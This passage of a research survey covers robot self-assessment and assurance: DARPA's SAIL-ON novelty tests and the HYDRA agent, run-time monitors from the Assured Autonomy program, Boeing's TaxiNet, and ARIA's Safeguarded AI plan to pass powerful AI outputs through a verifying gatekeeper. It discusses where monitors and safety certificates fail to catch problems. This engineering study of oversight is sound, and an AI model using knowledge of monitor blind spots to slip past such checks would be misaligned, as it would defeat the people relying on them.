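The researchers analyzed responses from 186 people recruited online, after excluding 37 who failed attention checks. Each watched three videos, one for each version and each kind of interference. Participants rated the proactive robot as more intelligent and trustworthy than the reactive one, and its explanations as easier to understand and better timed.

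The proactive robot spoke earlier than the reactive one and also gave a cause, so the experiment can't show which of these people valued. The main practical argument for naming a cause is that it helps people fix the problem faster, because a worker should move the bin if the screw is out of reach but clear the view if the camera is blocked. Participants only watched videos, so it is unknown whether they would have been faster. The higher trust is also hard to judge because the videos showed only faults that the checkers could catch. People might have trusted the robot just as much in situations where a checker was missing.

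How the robot delivers the message may matter less than what is in it. Ngo, Carter and Steinfeld (2024), in *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation During a Pick-and-Place Task*, had 24 people watch a robot in person as it failed to move blocks. The robot explained itself with head movements, either alone or combined with arm gestures, projected images or speech (Ngo, 2024, *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation*). People found speech the most humanlike, and projected images had about the same effect as arm gestures. These results are preferences, so they don't show that speech helped anyone understand the failure.

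### After the grant

The five-year grant ended in 2023. It funded basic research, so its results are mainly methods, metrics and experiments. The robots in these papers worked in simulators and laboratories, and the papers don't describe any use by the Navy. The team also held a workshop in 2020, *Assessing, Explaining, and Conveying Robot Proficiency for Human-Robot Teaming*, where at least one outside group presented its own self-assessment method.

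Much of the work needed for wider use remained to be done in 2023. Cao and colleagues called for reusable checkers, standard benchmarks, and tests on robot teams and more complex robots. They expected long or complicated jobs such as driving to be hard for the method. LeMasurier and colleagues had placed every checker in the robot's program by hand. They planned to use machine learning to match checkers to tasks, and to compare their fill-in-the-blank explanations with ones written by large language models.

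## DARPA's program on noticing that the world has changed

The Navy project's robots could report a broken assumption only if a programmer had written a checker for it. DARPA's Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON) program, which ran from 2019 to 2023, dealt with changes that no programmer had foreseen. In an open world, things can happen that a system's designers did not plan for. A novelty is a change that breaks an assumption behind the system's design or training.

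An agent that misses such a change can't judge its own competence, because it keeps making forecasts based on the old conditions, as the Amidar player did on altered boards.

DARPA announced SAIL-ON five days before it published the call for CAML. In DARPA's *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), the program manager, Ted Senator, asked readers to imagine that the rules of chess change in the middle of a game. The board might grow, rooks might start to move like bishops, or the aim might change to capturing all the opponent's pawns. Senator wanted a system that would recognize the change, work out what it was, adjust its play and update its model of the world. Makers of self-driving cars deal with rare events by retraining on data from tens of millions of miles. Senator thought it impractical to collect that much data for military vehicles driving off-road in hostile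 territory.

### Separating the testers from the builders

DARPA's call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), criticized the field because researchers often invented the surprises used to test their own systems. DARPA therefore divided the work. Some teams would each take one domain, such as a board game, and write software that changed it in unexpected ways. Others would build agents without knowing what the changes would be. A government team would check the results and try the agents on a military problem.

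DARPA chose six testing teams and ten agent teams, according to *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025). Senator co-wrote this retrospective with members of both kinds of team. The domains included Monopoly, Angry Birds, Minecraft, the shooting game ViZDoom, and the pole-balancing task CartPole. Other teams worked on recognizing images and human activities.

DARPA planned the program to run for 42 months in three phases. The first phase covered only changes to objects, and the last added changes to rules, goals and events. By the end, every agent had to handle all the types of change in three domains and in the military domain.

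### Eight types of novelty

DARPA included a draft hierarchy of novelties in the call and invited bidders to correct it. The teams revised it several times. Holder and colleagues illustrate the final version with chess. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) applies a slightly earlier version to a simulated fighter jet that must destroy an ammunition depot guarded by missile launchers.

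| Type | What changes | In chess | In the jet's mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things without goals | The board gains columns | There is a town nearby |
| Agents | Things with goals | The opponent uses a new opening | The missiles fly farther |
| Actions | How others act | The opponent takes longer to move | A launcher becomes mobile |
| Relations | Fixed relationships | Rooks and bishops swap starting places | A launcher is closer to civilians |
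| Interactions | How things affect each other | Capturing a piece also costs the player one | A sensor sends false data |
| Environment or rules | Conditions for everyone | All pieces move forward a square every three turns | Nobody may fire in certain zones |
| Goals | What others want | A player wins by capturing one piece of each type | A launcher's crew hunts the jet instead of guarding the depot |
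| Events | Things nobody in the game chose to do | Captured pieces return after a delay | An enemy fighter appears midway |

Chadwick and colleagues note that changes further down the list are more complex but not necessarily harder to detect or handle. For example, an opponent who takes longer over each move would hardly affect most chess programs, while a few extra columns on the board could make one useless.

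### A trial, with numbers

A SAIL-ON trial was a sequence of games or other tasks, beginning with ordinary ones. At a point unknown to the agent, the testing software introduced a change that lasted until the end. A baseline agent, a strong conventional system with no way of handling novelty, went through the same sequence. The testers ran many trials and varied when the change arrived.

Suppose a trial has 100 games of Monopoly and the change arrives in game 51.

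| | Baseline agent | SAIL-ON agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wins in games 1–50 | 30 | 30 |
| Wins in games 51–100 | 10 | 24 |
| Wins in the first five games after the change | 1 | 1 |
| Wins in the last five games | 1 | 4 |

If the SAIL-ON agent first reports a change after game 54, the detection delay is four games. If it reports one in game 30, the testers record a false alarm, and the trial does not count as a correct detection even if the agent catches the real change later. Over 20 trials, an agent with 14 correct detections, two false alarms and four misses has a detection rate of 70 percent and a false alarm rate of 10 percent.

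Two ratios measure recovery:

reaction performance = agent's success rate after the change / baseline's success rate before it

task improvement = agent's rate after the change / (agent's rate after + baseline's rate after)

In the example, reaction performance is 0.48 / 0.60, or 0.8. Task improvement is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.20), or about 0.71. A value of 0.5 would mean the two agents did equally well. The testers also calculated reaction performance for the first tenth of the games after the change, and task improvement for the first and last tenths. Here task improvement rises from 0.5 in the first five games to 0.8 in the last five, so the agent adapted and did not just start out better.

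Reaction performance compares an agent with the baseline rather than with its own earlier record, so an agent can score well even if its performance has dropped. An agent that won 90 percent of its games before the change and 60 percent afterwards would score a perfect 1.0 in this trial, because the baseline also won 60 percent.

None of the program's eight metrics required an agent to predict how well it would do under the new conditions. SAIL-ON tested the ability to notice change, which self-assessment depends on, but not self-assessment itself. An agent that passed these tests would tell the supply robot's operator that the ground had changed, but the operator would still have to guess whether the robot could cross it.

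### Results in Monopoly and Angry Birds

The Monopoly tests used a simulator called GNOME, which *Generating novelty in open-world multi-agent strategic board games* describes. Its changes included extra dice and a new order for the squares on the board. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) gives one agent's results from an independent evaluation, in which it played trials of 100 games against three opponents. They cover three kinds of change to the game's objects, apparently new classes, new attributes and new representations. The testers graded each change as easy, medium or hard. These are some of the results:

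| Change | Detected | Detected by best rival | Games won | Games won by best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.5% | 63.6% |
| Class, easy | 40% | 20% | 71.1% | 58.4% |
| Class, hard | 48% | 24% | 28.9% | 43.2% |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 90% | 94.4% | 68.5% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 20% | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| Representation, hard | 32% | 20% | 81.6% | 67.7% |

The agent's ability to detect a change was evidently different from its ability to cope with one. It missed about two-thirds of the hard representation changes but still won more often than in the ordinary game. It detected nearly half of the hard class changes, but its win rate fell to 28.9 percent, only slightly above the 25 percent that four equal players would average.

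Holder and colleagues draw the same lesson from the program as a whole. Some agents kept performing well because their methods never depended on what had changed, much as a robot with big enough wheels can cross mud without detecting it. Builders therefore had to decide how much effort to put into detecting changes and how much into coping with them. Detection is still useful in itself to an operator, because if the robot doesn't report the mud, the operator may send one with small wheels after it.

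In the Angry Birds tests, an agent fires birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. In *NovPhy*, Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) combined one novelty from each of eight types with five physical situations, such as rolling, falling and sliding. They designed each of the 40 combinations so that an agent could not solve it without encountering the novelty. They tested human players and 11 agents, three of which were designed to adapt.

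The people did far better than the agents. Some agents that were good at the normal tasks got significantly worse when a novelty appeared, and those that could adapt usually took longer than the people did. Gamage and colleagues point out that detecting a novelty was trivial in their tests, since an agent only had to register that its old solution had stopped working. Their results therefore measure how well agents adapt to novelty rather than how well they detect it.

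### How HYDRA repairs its model

HYDRA is an agent that detects a change in its world, diagnoses it and corrects its own model of that world. Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* and tested it in a three-dimensional CartPole, Angry Birds and a Minecraft-like game. Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues adapted it to military simulators in *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World*. Its mission was to send aircraft to destroy a radar station near a missile launcher and bring the aircraft home.

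Suppose the launcher's missiles suddenly fly farther than HYDRA's model assumes. HYDRA plans a route just outside the old range, and its model predicts that the aircraft will survive and the target will not. The missiles shoot the aircraft down. After the battle, HYDRA measures how far the result was from the prediction:

inconsistency = Σ γⁱ × (distance between the observed and predicted states at step i)

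γ makes later steps count for less, as in a Markov decision process, here because small errors build up over time. In the military simulators, several aircraft act at once and the steps don't line up, so the software compares only the final states. It also weights differences by importance, with each lost aircraft adding 10 points. In this case the total was 20.

HYDRA repairs its model when the inconsistency score exceeds a set threshold. It changes one variable by a fixed amount, simulates the same plan again and recalculates the inconsistency. It might lengthen the missiles' range by one square of the map, make the target tougher, or put a storm on the route. It keeps the change that brings prediction and observation closest together, and prefers the smallest change if several do equally well. Here it lengthened the range by one square. The repair took 74 seconds and removed 95 percent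 of the inconsistency. On the next mission, the aircraft took a new route and fired from outside the longer range. In one test, HYDRA needed three repairs to account for storms because they could be anywhere along the route.

HYDRA goes further than the Colorado group's Surprise Index, which can show that a model is wrong but not what to change. However, HYDRA can change only the variables its developers have chosen. For the military mission, these were storm areas, no-fly zones, protected sites near the target, the range of enemy missiles and the toughness of enemy equipment. Searching every variable in the model would have taken too long.

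HYDRA sometimes responded effectively despite a wrong diagnosis. In some tests, advanced enemy jets appeared or enemy aircraft changed their patrols. HYDRA had no variable for either change, so it inferred that the missiles had a longer range. It then kept its aircraft out of the area, which also kept them away from the jets. An operator who read that diagnosis would have prepared for the wrong threat.

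Holder and colleagues report something similar across SAIL-ON. The teams developed ways for agents to describe novelties, and in the final phase required them to use an agreed language, but the descriptions did not significantly improve adaptation. Holder and colleagues don't report whether the descriptions helped people, though accurate ones would probably be most useful to them.

### What the military demonstration showed

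DARPA planned to end the program with a demonstration on a military problem. Holder and colleagues confirm that the program developed a military domain for evaluating the agents, but they give no scores from it or from the three main evaluations. The most detailed published results come from Chao, of the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific, and colleagues.

The researchers ran campaigns of 20 battles and introduced a change at a random point in each campaign. They compared HYDRA with a version that could not detect changes or repair its model. In the simpler of two simulators, HYDRA detected all six types of change tested, usually after one battle, and raised no false alarms. It then destroyed the target in 85 to 100 percent of battles, except when a protected site was so close that the right decision was to abort. But after three of the changes, only half of the aircraft survived.

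The more realistic simulator was much harder:

| Change | Target destroyed before | Target destroyed after | Aircraft surviving after | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer missile range | 78% | 9% | 64% | 22% |
| Tougher enemy equipment | 83% | 64% | 93% | 17% |
| Severe weather | 100% | 71% | 100% | 0% |

The version without repair never destroyed the target after a change, so HYDRA did better in every case. With longer-range missiles, the main benefit was that some aircraft returned, whereas none did without repair. That is useful, but the mission still nearly always failed. Chao and colleagues explain that their model did not yet cover all of this simulator's ordinary randomness, which probably also accounts for the false alarms.

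The Navy team's scoring gives no points for a failed mission, half a point for an aborted one and a full point for a success. An agent could therefore earn half a point after every change by always turning back. Turning back is often the right response in a military setting when the agent doesn't understand the situation, but it requires very little understanding.

A larger problem is that the testers and the builders overlapped. Four of the seven people who adapted HYDRA had helped write the earlier paper that listed possible novelties for the military domain. The variables that HYDRA could change correspond closely to that list, which includes longer missile ranges, tougher enemy equipment and civilian sites. The agent even received a news report about the protected site. These results show that HYDRA can recover from changes its developers allowed for, which is useful, but SAIL-ON's aim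 was to handle changes they had not foreseen.

DARPA's separation of testers from builders worked better elsewhere. In *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues report that a dedicated evaluation team tested their Minecraft agent on novelties hidden from its developers, and that the agent completed its tasks efficiently. Holder and colleagues consider such secrecy essential, but admit that it makes results hard for reviewers to verify.

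DARPA's *SAIL-ON* lists the program as complete, and its 2023 finish fits the original plan. Some work continued afterwards. For example, *Coltrane* (Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) describes Charles River Analytics' agent, which looks for the smallest change to its model that would explain what it has observed. Another agent, from the company SIFT, met the program's targets in three domains, according to SIFT's own account in an award description on Inknowvation, which also mentions an option to apply the agent in the military demonstration. These sources give no sign that a military service adopted any of the agents.

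### Can novelty be defined without an agent?

One of SAIL-ON's aims was to develop an accepted theory of novelty, with measures of how hard each change would be for an AI system to handle. Its researchers disagreed about where to begin.

One approach, taken by Pat Langley, a coauthor of the retrospective, is to treat novelty as a transformation of the environment, such as a change in its layout, processes or constraints. This is convenient for testers, who can compare the old and new versions of a simulator and list the differences without reference to any agent.

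Goel and colleagues argue that novelty is always relative to an agent. A mass spectrometer is novel to a patient but not to the doctor who uses it every day. Something is novel to an agent, on their definition, if the agent has not experienced it and cannot derive it from what it knows. They then sort novelties by their effect on the agent's task:

- A prohibitive novelty defeats every plan the agent could make from its existing knowledge, though a plan exists for an agent that knows about the change. A robot may find a bridge closed and have to discover that a ferry can carry it across.
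- An obstructive novelty makes one of the agent's actions fail, which matters only if its plan includes that action.
- A beneficial novelty, such as a new road, allows a shorter plan.
- A nuisance novelty, such as a repainted house, offers no better plan and does not get in the way.

The same change can be prohibitive for one agent and a nuisance for another. In a borderline case from Chadwick and colleagues, an agent's model puts a missile's maximum range at 50 kilometers, and one flies 51. The agent has met something outside its model, but the difference would rarely affect a mission.

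Testers can define a change without an agent, but they need an agent to tell whether it matters and how much. In the Monopoly tests, the agent won more games after hard representation changes than after easy ones (81.6 against 75.0 percent), and it did better after medium attribute changes than with no change at all. Holder and colleagues conclude that there is no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance, and that difficulty depends heavily on the agent. The program produced a useful classification of changes, but not the measure of difficulty that DARPA had asked for.

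Walter Scheirer, a participant from the University of Notre Dame, goes further in *Open Issues in Open World Learning*. He asks whether the hierarchy has any theoretical basis and whether any existing theory makes predictions that would help someone design an agent.

### Do the results apply to other changes?

A test of surprises can include only surprises that someone has thought of. SAIL-ON's testers hid the particular changes, but the agent teams knew the games and the eight types of change. Scheirer warns that even small leaks of this kind can make the problem much easier, because they narrow an otherwise unlimited search. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their agent can't learn a novelty it has no way to represent, and that designers must anticipate novelties to some extent. A good score in SAIL-ON is therefore evidence that an agent can handle similar changes in similar games, but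 only weak evidence that it could handle a real battlefield or road.

A newer method avoids part of this problem by tailoring changes to the agent's strategy. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Their software identifies an assumption behind successful attempts at a task, such as permission to write to a certain folder, and changes the task so that the assumption no longer holds. It keeps the new version only if the old solution fails and another one works.

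On one set of tasks, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 97.0 to 74.5 percent after researchers changed the tasks. GPT-5.4-mini's rate fell from 94.5 to 61.9 percent, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's fell only from 89.4 to 74.2 percent. Success on the original tasks was a poor guide to how well a model would adapt. GPT-5.5 may have had an advantage, because the researchers also used it to create the changes and discarded any new task it never solved.

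The models often came across evidence of the change but didn't work out the cause, then repeated what had already failed. When Singh and colleagues gave them a correct description of what had changed, the models recovered a substantial part of the lost performance. SAIL-ON found that describing a novelty didn't help agents adapt to it, but its agents had to produce their own descriptions, and HYDRA's were sometimes wrong.

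Training on changed environments also helped models do better on the original tasks and on changes they had not seen, including some in a further set of tasks. Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues argue in *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning* that a fully developed system should get better at handling shocks by going through them, as an immune system does. The language models, by contrast, improved because researchers retrained them, a step Senator had hoped to avoid.

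## DARPA's Assured Autonomy program and its successors

DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, which began in 2018, used separate software to detect changes in a system's world, whereas SAIL-ON's agents had to detect them on their own. Assured Autonomy researchers tried to establish in advance where a learned component was safe. They then built monitors to stop the component, or replace it with something simpler, outside those limits, so the component doesn't have to assess its own competence.

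The program manager, Sandeep Neema, briefed bidders in August 2017. *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017) cited a RAND estimate that establishing a self-driving car's safety by testing alone could take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. Engineers could already assure the safety of an electronic brake that a driver operates, but not of one that brakes automatically when a neural network recognizes an obstacle.

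DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* calls the program's goal continual assurance, in which engineers make a provisional safety case during design and software keeps checking and updating it as the system and its surroundings change. Some teams worked on design and verification tools, some on monitors, and some on safety arguments that a computer can re-evaluate during operation. Other contractors supplied the vehicles and test problems, and, as in SAIL-ON, DARPA did not let them also develop the technology under test.

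Neema scheduled three phases, from May 2018 to April 2022. Under targets he called illustrative, by the end monitoring would use less than 10 percent of a system's computing resources, and 10 to 100 physical trials would replace 10,000 to 100,000. The program seems to have run as long as planned, since DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (May 2022) still described it in the present tense.

### A monitor that uses conformal prediction

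Vanderbilt University, one of the performers, developed a monitor that detects when a camera image is unlike the images a neural network trained on. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe how it works. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that ranks a new example against earlier ones:

1. Engineers collect extra images under the same conditions as the training images. These form the calibration set.
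2. A second neural network gives each calibration image a strangeness score. In one version, this network learns to turn training images into points close to a fixed center, and the score is the squared distance from that center.
3. In operation, the monitor scores each new image in the same way and calculates a p-value.
4. If the p-value is below a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

The p-value is the share of calibration images that are at least as strange as the new one:

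p = (number of calibration scores ≥ new score) / (number of calibration images)

Suppose the supply robot has 20 calibration images from dry gravel, and the four highest scores are 3.1, 3.4, 4.0 and 5.2. The alarm threshold for p is 0.1. A new image scores 3.2. Three calibration images score at least that high, so p is 3/20, or 0.15, and the robot carries on. The next image shows a puddle and scores 4.5. Only one calibration image scores at least that high, so p is 0.05 and the monitor raises an alarm.

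The method limits the rate of false alarms. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in a ranking of all the scores. Only the top two places trigger an alarm, so the chance of a false alarm is 2/21, or 9.5 percent. This holds however bad the strangeness score is, but a useless score would also miss the puddles.

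The guarantee requires the images to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Rain breaks this assumption because rainy images come from a different source. The monitor is supposed to detect this change, but the theorem guarantees no minimum detection rate. Operators usually worry more about missed alarms in unfamiliar conditions than about the false alarms in familiar conditions that the guarantee covers.

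Video causes another difficulty. At 20 images a second, a 5 percent false alarm rate means one false alarm every second. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore combine the p-values from several images into one number, which grows only when many of them are small:

M = Π a × pᵢᵃ⁻¹

The software averages M over all values of a between 0 and 1. With a fixed at 0.5, each p-value multiplies M by 0.5/√p. Three images in a row with p-values of 0.01 multiply M by 125, while three with p-values of 0.81 reduce it to about a sixth. But neighboring video frames look alike, so they are not strictly exchangeable. Cai and Koutsoukos assume that the frames in a short window differ mainly by random noise, and they acknowledge that the resulting p-values may not be independent, so the evidence for the finished monitor comes more from tests than from the theorem.

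The test used a simulated car approaching a stopped vehicle at 90 to 100 kilometers an hour. One network estimated the distance from camera images, and another controlled the brakes. The distance network had trained on 8,160 images with little or no rain. In one run, heavier rain threw its estimates off by almost 11 meters, and the car crashed.

In 92 of 200 runs, the rain was heavier than any in training. With the best settings, the monitor detected all 92 and raised no false alarms in the other 108. Detection took an average of 0.7 to 1 second, in which a car at that speed travels roughly 20 to 28 meters. The researchers appear to have chosen the settings on the same 200 runs, so the monitor might do slightly worse on new ones. Rain was the only condition they changed.

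In another test, the researchers painted lines on a simulated road to mislead a self-driving car. The monitor raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69. The monitor detects unfamiliar images but can't predict which ones the network will misjudge. BAE's MindfuL and UT Austin's introspective perception were designed to predict the errors themselves, which is more useful to an operator but requires a record of past errors.

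### Why Boeing's taxiing aircraft left the runway

The program's best-documented test problem was TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centerline and its angle to it. An ordinary steering controller then uses those estimates to steer the aircraft.

Boeing gave the taxiing system to researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, without telling them which images it had trained on. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes about 4,000 runs in the flight simulator X-Plane, with varying times of day, clouds, rain and starting positions. The aircraft started up to 8 meters from the centerline and up to 30 degrees off course. It had to get within 1.5 meters of the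 line in 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

| Version of TaxiNet | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly chosen conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |

The original network did badly in the dim early morning and veered off where another runway crossed its own. It also did badly on clear afternoons, despite the good light. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's shadow entered the picture shortly after noon. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the erratic afternoon performance disappeared. Unlike SRI's SHAP analysis, this experiment tested the suspected cause directly.

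The researchers also repeated the failed runs with the aircraft's true position in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the network had caused the failures, not the steering. Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and clouds. The version trained on evenly spread conditions still handled the runway intersection badly, so they then trained with more examples from that stretch.

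These are competence-controlling conditions, like the ones CAML's contractors looked for. The Berkeley team found them by searching in the X-Plane simulator before the aircraft moved. The method could find problems caused by shadows because X-Plane simulates them, but it would miss any problem that the simulator can't reproduce.

### Safety arguments that change during operation

Assured Autonomy's other main idea concerned the assurance case, which is engineers' argument that a system is safe. It breaks a claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. For the supply robot, the main claim might be that it will not hit anyone. One supporting claim would be that its camera software detects people 10 meters away, with a thousand successful daylight tests as evidence.

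Those daylight tests provide little evidence of how well the robot detects people at dusk. Neema called such evidence conditional and proposed that monitors check the conditions while the system runs. If a light sensor shows that it is getting dark, the daylight tests no longer support the claim about detecting people, and the main claim loses its support too. The robot can then slow down or stop. An ordinary assurance case is a document that engineers finish before the system goes into service, so it isn't updated as the light changes.

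Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, built a numerical version for TaxiNet. The claim to be assessed was that the aircraft is within 2 meters of the centerline. They divided the runway's width into nine strips, seven of them within that limit. A probabilistic model estimates the chance that the aircraft is in each strip, using the camera image, the network's latest outputs and the aircraft's earlier position. It also forecasts about two seconds ahead, roughly the time the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the limit.

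Confidence in the claim is the sum of the probabilities for the seven inner strips. The claim fails if the probabilities for the two outer strips add up to 30 percent or more. The engineers chose this threshold with their industrial partners to balance the risk of leaving the runway against the nuisance of stopping on it. The software turns the result into a command to continue, slow down or stop.

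In simulated tests, the model was most useful when TaxiNet's network had trained only in clear weather:

| Test conditions | Actual violations detected by TaxiNet's network | Actual violations detected by the model | Safe positions the model recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcast, 12:15 p.m. | 1% | 99% | 80% |
| Clear, 11:45 a.m. | 20% | 80% | 98% |

Under midday cloud, the model almost always detected that the aircraft had strayed too far, while the network almost never did. But the model also wrongly reported a violation for a fifth of the safe positions. An aircraft that stopped for every such report would often block the runway.

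The model is not really independent of machine learning either. It includes 280 decision trees trained to estimate the aircraft's position from runway images, and the team used about 37,000 images to build the whole model. Asaadi and colleagues designed it to spread its probabilities evenly when its inputs are unfamiliar, which they regard as cautious. But if it gave all nine strips the same probability, the two outer strips would total only 22 percent, which is below the threshold. The aircraft would then continue even though the model's output gave no indication of its position. A separate detector for unfamiliar images would have to cover this case.

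The number can change several times a second, but Asaadi and colleagues think it makes more sense to revise the written argument between missions, because people have to read it and be convinced. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), Denney and Pai later proposed a way to do this with records from operation. Suppose the original argument assumed that the aircraft would stray too far once in 10,000 taxi runs, but the records show that it did so three times in 5,000. The engineers should then raise the estimated risk and reconsider every claim that depended on it. The taxiing study tracked only one claim, whereas Neema had hoped for dynamic assurance cases with 1,000 pieces of conditional evidence.

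### Why an outside monitor is easier to certify

Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft electronics, took a more conventional approach to the taxiing problem. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) starts from the rules for aviation software. Engineers must show that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else, partly by tracing the code back to those requirements. They can't trace a neural network this way because no single weight corresponds to a requirement.

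Collins therefore left the network unverified and added software around it that engineers could verify. One monitor estimated the aircraft's position from GPS, another found the centerline by conventional image processing, and a third used acceleration measurements. A selector chose the estimate with the highest confidence, and a manager commanded the aircraft to continue, slow down or stop. Collins generated the code for the selector and the manager from formal specifications, along with proofs that it was correct.

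Collins tested this by running a network trained only on morning images in the simulator at 4 p.m. The monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The company showed this in videos but gave no success rate over many runs.

The arrangement follows ASTM F3269, a published standard for drones, which is meant to let companies change the learned component without certifying the whole aircraft again, if regulators agree. That would be a big practical advantage for a company that retrains its network every month, because it could not repeat a full certification each time. The monitors and their proofs would stay the same after retraining, while a self-assessment built into the network would change, and someone would have to check its calibration again.

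The main difficulty, which Cofer raises himself, is whether engineers can always write a monitor and a backup that are simpler than the learned component. They can for a taxiing aircraft. But if GPS is good enough to check the network's estimates, it is also good enough to steer by. The network is most valuable when GPS is unavailable, and then the monitors have to rely on their other, weaker sources.

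Other tasks don't have an equivalent of GPS. Engineers could easily write a monitor that stops the supply robot at the edge of a permitted area. But a monitor that judges whether brown ground ahead is firm would need to solve the same recognition problem as the robot's own software. An outside monitor can produce a definite result for the condition its designers chose, but it doesn't cover the rest of the task. It also runs only during the trip, so it can't help an operator decide beforehand whether to send the robot.

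A monitor also needs a safe alternative. A taxiing aircraft can stop, but one in flight can't, so for the later problem of avoiding other aircraft, Collins used a conventional planner as the backup. The monitor predicts where both aircraft will go under the network's plan and under the backup's, then chooses between the two plans. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) reports a demonstration with an intentionally defective network, again without figures.

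Collins also tried to prove properties of Boeing's collision-avoidance network directly, using Marabou, a program that checks a whole range of inputs at once instead of trying examples. Marabou showed that the aircraft always turns away from another one flying in the same direction less than 2,750 meters away, but sometimes fails to turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. Ordinary testing might have missed this failure. The proof works here because the network takes only a few numbers as input. In 2023, Cofer thought that engineers could soon justify using small networks of this kind even in the most safety-critical roles, but not image-interpreting networks such as TaxiNet, which are much larger and have requirements that are hard to write down.

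### Tests on real vehicles

The teams tested their software outside the simulator. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes three demonstrations from the first phase. On a small Boeing test aircraft, the software detected an obstacle during taxiing and steered around it. When something obscured the camera or added noise to its images, the software stopped the aircraft until it was safe to continue.

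HRL Laboratories put its software on a Polaris MRZR, a light military vehicle. The software separated ground from obstacles in laser measurements and had some proven correctness properties. Vanderbilt and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an underwater vehicle that inspected equipment on the seafloor without a map. According to DARPA, the vehicle needed much less time and energy than before and combined several missions into one.

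These tests are more realistic than most in this field, but DARPA published no counts of trials, missed hazards or false alarms. Neema said at the time that important work remained before anyone could deploy the technology.

DARPA promised public tools, and the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal still offers them. Shield AI (2025), which makes software for military drones, is building a system of several run-time monitors to meet the newer version of the ASTM standard. This is evidence that such monitors are useful to industry. But the company credits a partner who spent decades on automatic collision avoidance at NASA, so its work is not evidence that DARPA's program caused their adoption.

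### Putting rules inside the learner

A monitor doesn't make the learned component any easier to understand. In its 2022 call for Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), DARPA asked for AI that combines machine learning with symbolic reasoning, which works with explicit facts and rules. For example, the supply robot's neural network might recognize water in an image, and a written rule might forbid the robot to enter water deeper than its axles. Engineers can read the rule and prove that the planner obeys it, but they still can't prove that the network will recognize the water, which is the hardest part of the problem.

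Collins won a place in the program with NeuroSPAR, a project on autonomous surveillance. Its plans carried over much of the earlier work, including run-time monitors and dynamic assurance cases. Cofer argued in 2023 that purely data-driven systems need unsustainable amounts of data and often still lack assurance, which is a reason to try the hybrid approach. He presented that approach as a plan, without results.

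### ARIA's change of plan

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began a more ambitious £59 million program, Safeguarded AI, in 2024. The original plan was to have powerful AI systems control things like power grids, but only through a "gatekeeper" that would let an output through if it came with a mathematical guarantee of safety. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only in this way.

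The guarantee would come from a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised thesis of May 2026, gives the example of a Lyapunov function, which engineers use to prove that a system settles down. Suppose a controller halves the supply robot's distance d from its planned path at every step. Take the function V = d². After one step, its value is (d/2)², a quarter of what it was:

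V(next) = V/4

This holds for every starting distance, so the robot must keep getting closer to the path. An AI can search for such a function by any means, and nobody has to trust the AI, because a small, reliable program checks the result. Ammann's team wants to apply this to neural networks, where finding a certificate by hand is hopeless.

The proof still applies only to the model. If mud makes the wheels slip so that d grows by a tenth at each step, the robot drifts off its path even though the proof is correct. Ammann plans to include a run-time monitor that checks whether observations agree with the model, which again raises the question of what the monitor can detect. As AI takes over the proofs, people will have to concentrate on checking the specifications and assumptions, and Ammann devotes part of the program to tools for that.

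By April 2025, ARIA had chosen nine teams to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). In November 2025 it canceled a competition to choose a team to develop specialized AI for writing proofs. David Dalrymple, then the program's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. He had also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win. ARIA moved the competition's £18 million to the software tools for modeling and proof.

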